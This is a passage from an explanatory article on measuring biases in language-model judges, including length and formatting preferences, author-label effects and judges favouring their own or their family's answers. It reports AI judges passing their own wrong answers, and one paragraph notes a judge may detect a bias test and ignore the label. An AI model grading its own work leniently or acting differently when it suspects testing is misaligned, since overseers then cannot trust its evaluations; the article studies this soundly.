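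The prompt also affected the results. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same request reduced Claude's bias toward markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. A prompt that also asked for scores on five criteria, including completeness, raised Claude's length bias to +0.14. When run with the answers in both orders, that prompt raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. The padded pairs showed Claude shifting toward longer answers while its agreement with human labels clearly improved, so a team using either test alone would have missed one of these changes.

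### Is a preference for markdown a bias?

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily an error. Soumik's results by topic fit this idea. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time on mathematics and factual questions but showed no net preference on creative writing, where headings and bullet points help little. GPT-4o leaned toward plain prose on creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Each result comes from only ten pairs, each shown in both orders.

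Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers to see whether people share the preference. They picked markdown in 57% of their 60 choices. On the same pairs, the markdown share was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human share.

The gap is large, but the human labels are weak support for Soumik's claim that it proves the four judges are biased. The two human readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely above chance, and one of them had designed the study. They also saw the formatting as headings and bold type, whereas a language model receives the raw asterisks and hash signs. The comparison does show that the judges are far more uniform than these two readers. If the readers' mixed choices are typical, a target that formats everything in markdown could gain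 many more wins from such a judge than from people.

### Why the correlations and the padded pairs disagree

Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest length bias on the padded pairs but one of the smallest correlations on MT-Bench. Part of the reason is that length bias, like position bias, depends on how close the two answers are in quality. The padded pairs are meant to differ only in length, whereas most MT-Bench pairs differ in quality.

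A rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. Humans labeled 24% of the 400 MT-Bench pairs in Soumik's sample as ties. If Llama preferred the longer answer as strongly on those pairs as on the padded ones, and length made no difference on the others, the correlation between being longer and winning would be about 0.24 × 0.44, or 0.11. That is a hundred times the value in the table. Length differences may be smaller in MT-Bench than in the padded pairs, which would lower the estimate, but probably not by a factor of a hundred.

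Another possibility is that the longer answers in MT-Bench are worse on average, which would hide a preference for length. But that would lower the correlation for every judge. If it brought Llama's down to zero, it would push those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 well below zero, since these two showed no preference for longer answers on the padded pairs. Theirs are close to zero too. All 21 correlations are closer to zero than one would expect from chance alone. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error would typically move a true correlation of zero by about 0.02, and the largest of the 21 values is half that. The judges read the same pairs and often agree, so this could be one coincidence rather than 21 separate ones.

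The near-zero correlations could also come from how the two orders were combined, which Norman and colleagues' definition does not specify. Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer, and answer X is 200 words longer than answer Y. With X first, the length difference is +200 and X wins. With Y first, the difference is −200 and X wins again. Recording the winner by position gives a strong positive correlation across such pairs, but recording the winner as X both times, while still recording length by position, gives exactly zero. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Soumik found and corrected a similar mistake. Until someone rules it out, the near-zero correlations are weak grounds for dismissing length bias.

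### Checking that an edit changed nothing else

Xu and colleagues used much lighter edits than Soumik. A language model added a few linking phrases to an answer or trimmed it slightly. One of their examples is a 28-word answer to a question about a man lying on moss. The longer version has 44 words and opens with a phrase about "looking carefully at the passage", and the shorter one has 19. Even these light edits changed how certain the answer sounded, as well as its length. In the longer version, the choice is the "most appropriate answer in this case", which is more tentative than the original. The shorter one drops the word "typically" from a claim about where moss grows, which makes the claim more definite.

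To check their edits, Xu and colleagues had six computer science students compare 500 edited answers with the originals, half edited for length and half for tone. Three students rated each pair on a scale from 1 (the edited version was much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning equal. For the length edits, the average was 3.01 on factual consistency, 2.96 on completeness and 2.94 on overall quality. About 6% of the individual ratings for overall quality were below 3. A statistical test confirmed that every average was within 0.30 of 3.

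The judges' scores fell much more for shortened answers than they rose for lengthened ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge for which Xu and colleagues give details, scored the original answers 5.84 out of 10 on average. It scored the longer versions 0.16 higher and the shorter ones 0.60 lower. The drop for shorter versions ranged from 0.39 on school mathematics problems to 0.82 on difficult science questions.

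The student ratings do not fully show whether that loss was unfair, because the published averages combine longer and shorter versions. If the students had rated the longer versions 3.15 and the shorter ones 2.73, the average would still have been 2.94. A judge that marked an answer down for being terse was also not breaking any rule, because its instructions, to be strict and rate the response from 1 to 10, did not define quality or mention length.

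For each type of edit in VoirDire, Shin and Sala specify the feature and passage to change, a rule for changing it, and what must stay the same. An edit for concision tells the rewriting model to remove repetition but keep the claims, numbers and sentiment. A program then discards any pair that fails its checks. These checks can run on thousands of answers without human labour, but they work better for numbers and quoted text than for meaning. A program can confirm that a rewrite kept "14 days" more easily than it can tell whether the sentence around it has become misleading. Shin and Sala acknowledge that it is difficult to guarantee that an edit preserves what the judge is supposed to measure.

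In an older set of edited answers used for testing, a formatting edit could also change the content. The edits were meant to make answers more attractive through formatting. One original answer says that night and day occur because the Earth rotates on its axis. The "formatted" version puts words in bold and adds an icon, but it also adds that the side facing the Sun has daylight, which makes the explanation more complete. A panel of judges changed its average score by about half a point on such pairs, and some of that change may have been deserved.

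In some tasks, length can't be changed without changing the content. A longer résumé usually lists more jobs, skills or achievements, which a recruiter ought to count, so shortening it removes evidence about the candidate. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) excluded such cases in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which looked for hidden influences on language models that screened job applicants, approved loans and admitted students. One model proposed features that might matter and wrote versions of each application with and without them, and a second model checked whether the versions differed in anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed features. On a sample, the second model's ratings were within one point of those of human annotators 80% of the time.

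A filter of this kind makes the remaining results more believable, but it also excludes any feature that always changes along with the content, however strongly that feature affects the model. The filter may also miss some edits that change more than one feature. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved more loans when the application had a formal tone (by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points) and when the applicant seemed proficient in English (by 3.5 and 4.8 points). These effects are so similar that the two edits may have changed much the same thing.

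### Rewriting twice

A rewriter that preserves every fact still leaves its own habits in the text, so comparing the rewrite with the original mixes their effects with the effect of length. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite cancels out the effects of these habits by comparing two rewrites with each other.

Suppose a text's score is its quality, plus β if it is long, plus h if the rewriter has edited it. The table shows what each comparison measures when the original answer is long and when it is short.

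| Starting text | One rewrite: long score minus short score | Two rewrites: long score minus short score |
|---|---|---|
| Long | original − shortened = β − h | shortened then lengthened − shortened = β |
| Short | lengthened − original = β + h | lengthened − lengthened then shortened = β |

Suppose a judge adds 1 point for length and 0.5 for the rewriter's polish. A long reply from target A scores 7. The shortened version loses 1 point for length and gains 0.5 for polish, so it scores 6.5, and the measured effect of length is only 0.5 points. If the rewriter then expands the shortened version, the result is both long and polished and scores 7.5. The two rewrites differ by 1 point, which is the correct effect of length. Comparing short original replies with a single expanded rewrite would have overestimated the effect at 1.5 points.

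Double rewriting can keep the comparison fair even when the rewriter loses some content. If the rewriter drops the refund deadline while shortening a reply, and then expands the reply from the short version alone, both rewrites will lack the deadline. Comparing the short version with the original would have favored the original, which still includes the deadline.

Double rewriting fails when the rewriter's habits differ between lengthening and shortening. A model may add useful examples when it lengthens a text and remove them when it shortens one. Both comparisons in the last column would then include the value of the examples. Double rewriting controls for the rewriter's general style, but it still needs a separate check that the longer version says nothing more than the shorter one. It also takes two rewrites per answer.

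### Edits that should change nothing

Adding a typo or removing a comma is a useful control for all of these tests, because it changes the text but, under most scoring guides, should not affect the verdict. If such edits change verdicts almost as often as padding does, the changes after padding are poor evidence of length bias.

Suppose the parcel company has a judge pass or fail 200 transcripts for honesty, then do the same for two edited versions of each.

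| Edit | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Flip rate | Net change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comma removed | 7 | 9 | 8% | −1 point |
| Replies padded | 17 | 5 | 11% | +6 points |

Like Judges X and Y, the two edits have similar flip rates but differ in the direction of their flips. The flips after the comma edit are almost evenly split, while most of the flips after padding favour the longer text. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would arise by chance only about once in 60 tries. Arcuschin and colleagues base their test on this comparison, counting the flips in each direction and checking whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain.

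When a harmless edit flips a judge's verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong, provided the transcript has one correct verdict and the edit did not change it. The flip does not show which one. If removing a comma turns a pass into a fail, the judge may have overlooked a misleading statement the first time and caught it the second. Because each flip involves one wrong verdict, the average error rate over the two versions must be at least half the flip rate, or 4% for the comma edit. It could be far higher, because a judge that makes the same mistake on both versions does not flip.

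An edit intended to be harmless has to leave the score a reply deserves unchanged. A typo that turns "can't refund" into "can refund" reverses the reply's meaning, and if the scoring guide covers writing quality, even a misspelling that preserves the meaning should lower the score.

For numerical scores, Shin and Sala measure a judge's sensitivity as the square root of its average squared change in score across their edits. They then divide by the spread of the judge's original scores so that judges with different ranges are comparable. This measure also combines bias with instability, because

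average squared change = (average change)² + variance of the changes

Suppose one judge raises the score of every padded answer by half a point, while another raises half of the scores and lowers the rest by the same amount. Both judges have the same sensitivity, but only the first has a length bias. Across Shin and Sala's panels of small open models, the more sensitive judges' scores tended to track the reference labels less well, although the strength of this relationship varied between datasets.

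## Changing the stated author while keeping the text

A label test changes the author named in the prompt and leaves the answer unchanged. This avoids the main problem with padding and reformatting, which is that the rewriter may also alter the content. The stated author is irrelevant whenever the scoring guide covers only the text, as the parcel company's honesty guide does.

### Crossing the real author with the stated one

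Suppose the company's judge is the same model as target A. The company can show the judge one of A's transcripts with no stated author, with a true label ("these replies are your own") or with a false label ("these replies come from another language model"). For target B's transcripts, the true and false labels are swapped.

A test with only true labels cannot isolate the effect of the label. If A's transcripts outscore B's, the judge may be responding to the words "your own", but A's replies may also be better, or the judge may like their style. False labels separate these explanations, because each transcript then appears under both descriptions. In symbols,

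score = m + L × label + S × source + I × label × source

Here label is 1 for "your own" and 0 for "another language model", and source is 1 if the judge's own model really wrote the text and 0 if not. The four combinations have these expected scores:

| Real author | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own model | m + L + S + I | m + S |
| Another model | m + L | m |

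L is the label effect, S is the source effect, and I is the interaction, meaning any extra effect that the label "your own" has when it is true. The two cells with true labels differ by L + S + I, so comparing only those cells can measure only the sum.

The four cells still do not show which label is responsible. If L is 0.4, "your own" may add 0.4 points, "another language model" may subtract 0.4, or both may contribute. The company needs the unlabelled scores to find out. If it labels every outside assistant "another language model" and sets a pass mark of 7, a penalty for that label would fail some assistants that deserve to pass, but a bonus for "your own" would not affect them.

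### An experiment without writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, applied this design to material that contained no model's prose. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story and repeated this 30 times, giving 300 sets in total. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier, which compared each set with the most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

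In the first experiment, the same ten models judged all 300 sets three times each without labels, which made 9,000 runs. They scored each set from 1 to 7 on originality, on coherence, on how far the constraints depended on one another, and on whether the story had a point worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average than other models' sets. The gap ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets among the best, so Kimi's high opinion of them was not necessarily a bias. Chae and colleagues allowed for this with a regression:

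score = m + P × self + judge + selector + set

The variable self is 1 when a judge scores a set that it chose, so P measures self-preference. The judge term adjusts for how severely each judge scores, the selector term for the general quality of each model's choices, and the last term for the same set being scored more than once.

With all ten judges, P was +0.18. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between sets. In every category, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Without those two, P dropped to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. A judge that gives everything a similar score can look biased in this regression, because if the other judges rate its sets poorly, its own middling scores for them will be higher than the regression predicts.

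As a check, Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let P vary across them. The average P was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its standard deviation across judges was 0.41. The result therefore rules out a sizeable preference shared by the eight discriminating judges, but some of them may favour their own sets while others mark theirs down.

The second experiment added the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", which named no company or model. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each with one set the judge had chosen and one chosen by another model. The judge's unlabelled scores for the two sets had to be within 0.25 points of each other overall and within one point in each category. The judge then scored every set separately under both labels, three times each, for 4,800 runs across all judges.

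| Who really chose the set | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression used the four-cell formula and also adjusted for the judge and the set. It estimated L at 0.43, S at 0.02 and I at −0.01, the same values as subtracting the cells of the table gives. Only L differed reliably from zero. Labeling a set "your own" therefore raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had really chosen it. The label's effect was 0.53 points for originality and 0.29 for coherence.

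The unlabelled scores from the first experiment show the direction of the shift. Five other judges followed the same pattern as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7's pattern resembled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

| Judge | "Your own" compared with no label | "Another language model" compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
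| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over all ten judges, the label "your own" raised scores by 0.15 and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28, so the penalty made up about two-thirds of the gap between the two labels. This split is less certain than the gap itself, because the sentence that opened the labelled prompt and named the author also described the set as made for writing a story. That description may have shifted scores under either label, which could explain why Llama 4 Maverick's scores fell under both.

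Story constraints are an unusual thing to judge, so Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. Another model first rewrote the proposals in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The real author again made no reliable difference. A label can apparently raise scores on one criterion and lower them on another, which an overall score would not show.

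### Human and AI as labels

Most label tests compare "human" with "AI". Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Label Effects* that both people and AI judges gave higher trust ratings to information labelled "human" than to the same information labelled "AI". Their eye-tracking data showed that the people relied heavily on the label.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the size of such an effect in people and models on the same task. They took 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two passages better matched the style. Each person saw no labels, true labels or reversed labels throughout, while the models went through all three conditions. The table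 shows how often each group chose the AI passage, including in two follow-ups with only models.

| Evaluators and labels | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift from true to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
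| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

The original labels contrasted a celebrated author, Queneau, and his translator with GPT-4. The effect was about a third smaller under neutral wording, although Haverals and Martin describe it as comparable in size. Some of the original 34.3 points therefore probably came from Queneau's name or from the phrase "AI-generated". The finding that models are 2.5 times as susceptible as people also depends on the original labels, because no people took part in the follow-ups.

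Every pair had one "human" label and one "AI" label, so even with the unlabelled condition, we cannot tell whether the "human" label raised a passage's chance of being preferred or the "AI" label lowered it. That would require a condition with a label on only one passage.

One of the 30 styles, the lipogram, has a rule that anyone can check, which is to leave out a chosen letter, here e. GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. The models chose this flawed version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were true and in 23 of 36 when the labels credited it to a human. People chose it in 12 of 31 cases with true labels and in 6 of 33 with false ones, so the false label did not make them more lenient.

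In a second study, 14 models compared passages written by each of the 14 with Queneau's. Reversing the labels changed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 matched comparisons. Overall, verdicts shifted by 25.8 points toward the passage labeled as human, which implies that about nine in ten of the changed verdicts favored the passage with that label. The judges' explanations also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when his passage was labeled as human, and called the same words excessive when it was labeled as AI.

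*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse contrast between people and models. In the study, 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments on a five-point scale, and half of the comments contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when the label named an AI as the author, and 3.35 when it named a human. Compared with no label, the human label raised people's ratings and the AI label barely changed them. The models' ratings did not differ reliably between any two labels.

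The choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement, since both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and every model that Haverals and Martin tested was biased toward the human label. A label may have less influence on judgments of logic than on judgments of literary taste, although the lipogram shows that a clear rule does not always prevent the bias. The format may also matter. Haverals and Martin forced a choice between two passages that the models judged about equally good, so a slight shift in preference could reverse the result. Nahar and colleagues collected separate ratings, which the same shift would change only slightly.

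Results from newer models fit this second explanation. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". Texts scored 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename had an AI's name instead of a person's. All three judges had this bias, but it would rarely change the result of a comparison unless the scores were close.

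### Real model names bring in reputation

A label such as "Claude" marks a text as a Claude judge's own, but it also names a well-known product. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, showed how much the effects of self-recognition and brand name can differ. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best of the three posts for each title under no labels, true labels and two sets of false labels. The table shows how often each judge picked the post it had actually written.

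| Judge | No labels | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 54% as "ChatGPT", 18% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% as "Claude" |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% as "Gemini" |

The results with false labels suggest that all three judges took "Claude" as a sign of good quality and "Gemini" as a sign of poor quality. This is a simpler explanation than the one true labels alone would suggest, that Claude favours itself and Gemini disparages itself. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, because there were only ten titles and each condition changed the labels on all three posts at once, so a post's share of the votes also depended on the labels on the other two.

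In Pardasani and Singh (2026), *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, judges scored answers first with the author hidden and then with the true author named. Of 36 comparisons across two broad types of question, three were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

Chae and colleagues avoided the problem by never naming a model. Another solution is to use one judge from each company and average the results. Suppose that the names "Claude", "Gemini" and "ChatGPT" are worth c, g and o points to every judge, and that each judge adds a bonus s for its own name. The gap between the Claude judge's score under its own name and its average score under the two rival names is then

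s + c − (g + o)/2

The other two judges' gaps have the same form. If the brand effects c, g and o are the same for all three judges, they cancel in the average of the three gaps, leaving only s.

In Popov's first study, the same three judges scored four documents that Popov had written himself, 152 times under each of six filenames. The gap was −0.04 for the GPT judge, −0.10 for the Claude judge and +0.05 for the Gemini judge. This gives an s of about −0.03 on a ten-point scale, so on average the judges gave no bonus for their own names.

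Some single documents show large effects that don't appear in that average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a chapter of a popular book 0.56 points lower when it carried Claude's name than when it carried a rival's, and it scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher. With 152 repeats per filename, noise is far too small to explain these differences. A company that checked only the average would conclude that this judge ignores names, even though a particular document could pass or fail because of the name on it.

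### Being told the author and recognising the author

A false label works as intended only if the judge accepts it. The experiment by Chae and colleagues provides an indirect check. If the judges had ignored false labels, only their own sets would have received the bonus for "your own", and only other models' sets would have received the penalty for "another language model". The real source would then have affected the scores, but S was only 0.02. However, those sets were hard to recognise, whereas Wright's translation of Queneau has been in print since 1958, and a model trained on it may recognise that GPT-4 did not write it. Rejecting the label for this reason would make the effect of reversed labels look smaller than it is.

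An unusual label can also reveal that the judge is being tested. Ordinary tasks rarely include a statement that the judge wrote the text it is evaluating, and a judge that detects signs of a bias test may ignore the label. Nahar and colleagues explained the source labels in their instructions so that people and models would notice them, which may also have led the models to guard against bias. A finding of no effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge might still respond to a name in the middle of a long transcript.

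How the judge receives the label also matters. Popov's main experiments included the filename in the prompt as text, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exam answer an average score of 3.56 with a neutral filename and 4.25 with one naming Claude. When Popov ran the judge through Claude's own software, pasting in the text produced almost no difference (5.57 and 5.58). Uploading files reversed the effect, with averages of 4.77 for the neutral filename and 4.49 for the one naming Claude. This was an exploratory check with one judge and one document, but it suggests that a team should test labels in the same form its judge will receive them.

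Even a believable label tests only the effect of telling the judge who the author is. In many real uses the judge isn't told, but it may recognise its own style, or like that style without knowing whose it is. Popov's second study measured the two effects separately on texts by each judge's own model family. The first column below adjusts for how harshly each judge scores and how well each family writes.

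| Judge | Extra points for its own family's text, no author named | Extra points when the filename names its own family and not a rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

Hiding the author's name removes only the effect in the second column. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that would remove a bias of 0.02 points and leave one of 0.34.

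## Comparing a judge's scores for its own work and for others' work

A counterfactual edit cannot measure a judge's preference for its own work when no author is named. Researchers can change a filename without changing the text, but to change the real author they need a new text from another model, and that text may be better or worse. They therefore use matched comparisons. They compare how a judge evaluates its own answers with how it evaluates other models' answers, or with how other judges evaluate the same answers, and try to control for differences in quality. The amount of self-preference they find depends heavily on how they control for quality.

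### The raw gap

The simplest measure is a judge's average score for its own answers minus its average score for others' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an influential early study, reported that leading models of the time preferred their own news summaries. The preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own text.

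The raw gap between a judge's scores for its own work and for others' work reflects differences in quality as well as any preference for its own work. Suppose target A's transcripts deserve an 8 on average and target B's a 6.5. If A's model is the judge and is perfectly fair, it will score its own transcripts 1.5 points higher than B's and look biased. If B's model is the judge and adds an undeserved half point to its own transcripts, it will give B a 7 and A an 8. Its gap will be −1, so it will look as if it marks itself down.

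Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found this problem in real data. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures judges' preference for answers from their own family. In the table, support is a family's average share of the vote, with conflicting verdicts split evenly.

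| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The raw gap is the support a judge gives its own family minus the average support it gives the other three families. It mostly reflects the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95, and it makes Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased. The corrected gap compares different judges on the same answers, so differences in answer quality cancel out. Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally by this measure.

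### Using a panel as the reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, apply the same idea to a judge's own answers. Their reference is a panel of three models from other families, whose combined verdicts they call gold judgments:

DBG score = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the panel gives the same answers)

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B both judged the same pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5. Without the panel's figure, the two models' scores could suggest that Qwen favours itself.

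The DBG score depends on the panel's accuracy. Chen and colleagues checked their panel against human judgments on 100 items. The panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and the humans gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74 items, so most of the 26 disagreements cancelled out. With so few items, the three-point difference has a standard error of about five points, so the check cannot show that the panel is accurate enough to support a DBG score of two or three points. Also, if all three panel members overrate markdown, a judge whose own answers use it heavily will seem to underrate them.

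A second problem is that a weak judge can get a high DBG score without preferring its own answers, even if the panel is perfect. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, so if they deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score will be 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7, while the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, but random choices could also explain the small model's high score.

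### Earned and unearned self-preference

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses such tasks to separate a judge's preference for its own correct answers from its preference for its own wrong ones.

Suppose targets A and B each calculate 100 refunds, and exactly one of them is right each time: A on 70 and B on 30. A's model is the judge. It votes for A on 63 of the 70 that A got right and on 12 of the 30 that A got wrong. The 63 votes are earned and the 12 are unearned. The overall gap combines two kinds of error:

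gap = (share A got wrong × unearned rate) − (share A got right × rate of rejecting A's right answers)

= (0.30 × 40%) − (0.70 × 10%) = 5 points

A judge could have a gap of zero and still often vote for its own wrong answers, if it also rejected enough of its right ones. The unearned rate, here 40%, isolates the harmful votes, which are those for the judge's own wrong answers.

The 2025 study found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but that much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Unjustified votes were most common on questions where the judge's own answer was poor. This could reflect self-preference, but a simpler explanation is that a model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them.

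### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test that explanation directly. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and find another model whose answer was also worse than that reference. The judge then compares each of the two losing answers with the reference, in both orders. The measure is

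bias = average of [ P(vote for own losing answer) − P(vote for the other model's losing answer) ]

If A's model votes for its own wrong refund calculations 40% of the time and for another model's wrong calculations 36% of the time, its self-preference is 4 percentage points. The other 36 points reflect the difficulty of judging those questions.

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this baseline, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows their results, averaged over the judges in each task.

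| Task | Results | Votes for own losing answer | Bias left after the baseline | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 49.1% | +6.9 points | 7 |
| Mathematics | 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 | 2 |
| Code | 11 | 32.7% | +4.4 | 7 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38.4% | +6.6 | 5 |
| Translation and truthfulness | 6 | 33.6% | +7.9 | 6 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
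| News summaries | 4 | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 |

Of the 54 results, 28 remain significant and 21 are zero or negative. Across the 50 results that exclude news summaries, the baseline removes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving an average bias of 4.8 points. The remaining bias is more informative than the percentage removed, because the starting figure was a poor measure of bias. Even a judge that guessed would start at 50%.

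Qwen2.5-0.5B illustrates the correction. It voted for its own losing AlpacaEval answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time. Its large DBG score therefore seems to have come from guessing.

The baseline also has weaknesses. Some mathematics results are based on few wrong answers, so a bias can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Qwen2.5-7B still showed a bias of 9.4 points in mathematics, but on only 29 questions. On open-ended tasks, two answers can both lose to the reference without being equally bad. For the news summaries, which were the basis of the original 2024 finding, the judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the substitute summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. If the substitutes lost to the reference more narrowly than the judges' own summaries did, a fair judge would vote for them more often, which could explain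 the large negative figures.

On MMLU, the clearest remaining signals come from large models. Llama 3.3 70B kept a bias of 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B kept 19.3, whereas Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −12.6. Part of this could be consistency of belief, where a model repeats its own mistake when it judges, without favouring its own text. For example, if A's model wrongly calculates a refund as £12, it may reach £12 again as the judge and prefer its own answer to another model's equally wrong £9.

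Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, the bias barely changed for Qwen2.5-32B (from 11.6 to 11.8 points), fell for Qwen2.5-72B (from 12.8 to 7.9) and rose for Llama 3.3 70B (from 4.4 to 13.5). Repeated mistakes therefore do not explain all of the self-preference in these models.

It is less clear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. The 2025 study reported that it reduced unearned votes, but with the baseline in place, Qwen2.5-7B's bias rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on mathematics when it reasoned first, and disappeared on MMLU.

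### Yes/no scoring guides

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favor their own answers even when grading against narrow yes/no criteria. They used 12 models, each as both judge and target. For every criterion that an answer failed, they recorded whether the judge wrongly passed it. They then divided each judge's rate of false passes on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

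The comparison used three benchmarks. IFEval has formal instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests, so a program can check responses to both. HealthBench has medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of them subjective. It has no answer key for new responses, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

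| Benchmark | False passes on its own answers | False passes on unrelated models' answers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21.9% (7 of 32) | 14.9% | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 (16.6 to 24.6) |
| HealthBench | 8.3% (998 of 12,054) | 5.4% | 1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) |

The ratio of 20 is probably not all favouritism. GPT-5 is good at programming, so its failures tend to be subtle, while a weaker model's program may fail in obvious ways. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. This makes the tests equally hard, but the programs can still differ in how visible their errors are. GPT-5 may also misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges one. Pombal and colleagues did not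 repeat Roytburg and colleagues' check for identical mistakes, so their results don't show how much of the ratio such misreadings explain.

The HealthBench result is smaller but easier to interpret. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 on criteria that both it and a comparable model had failed. Its final scores for itself were 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel's, after adjusting for its general severity. Of the 12 judges, six had ratios reliably above 1, four had ratios reliably below 1, and two showed no clear difference.

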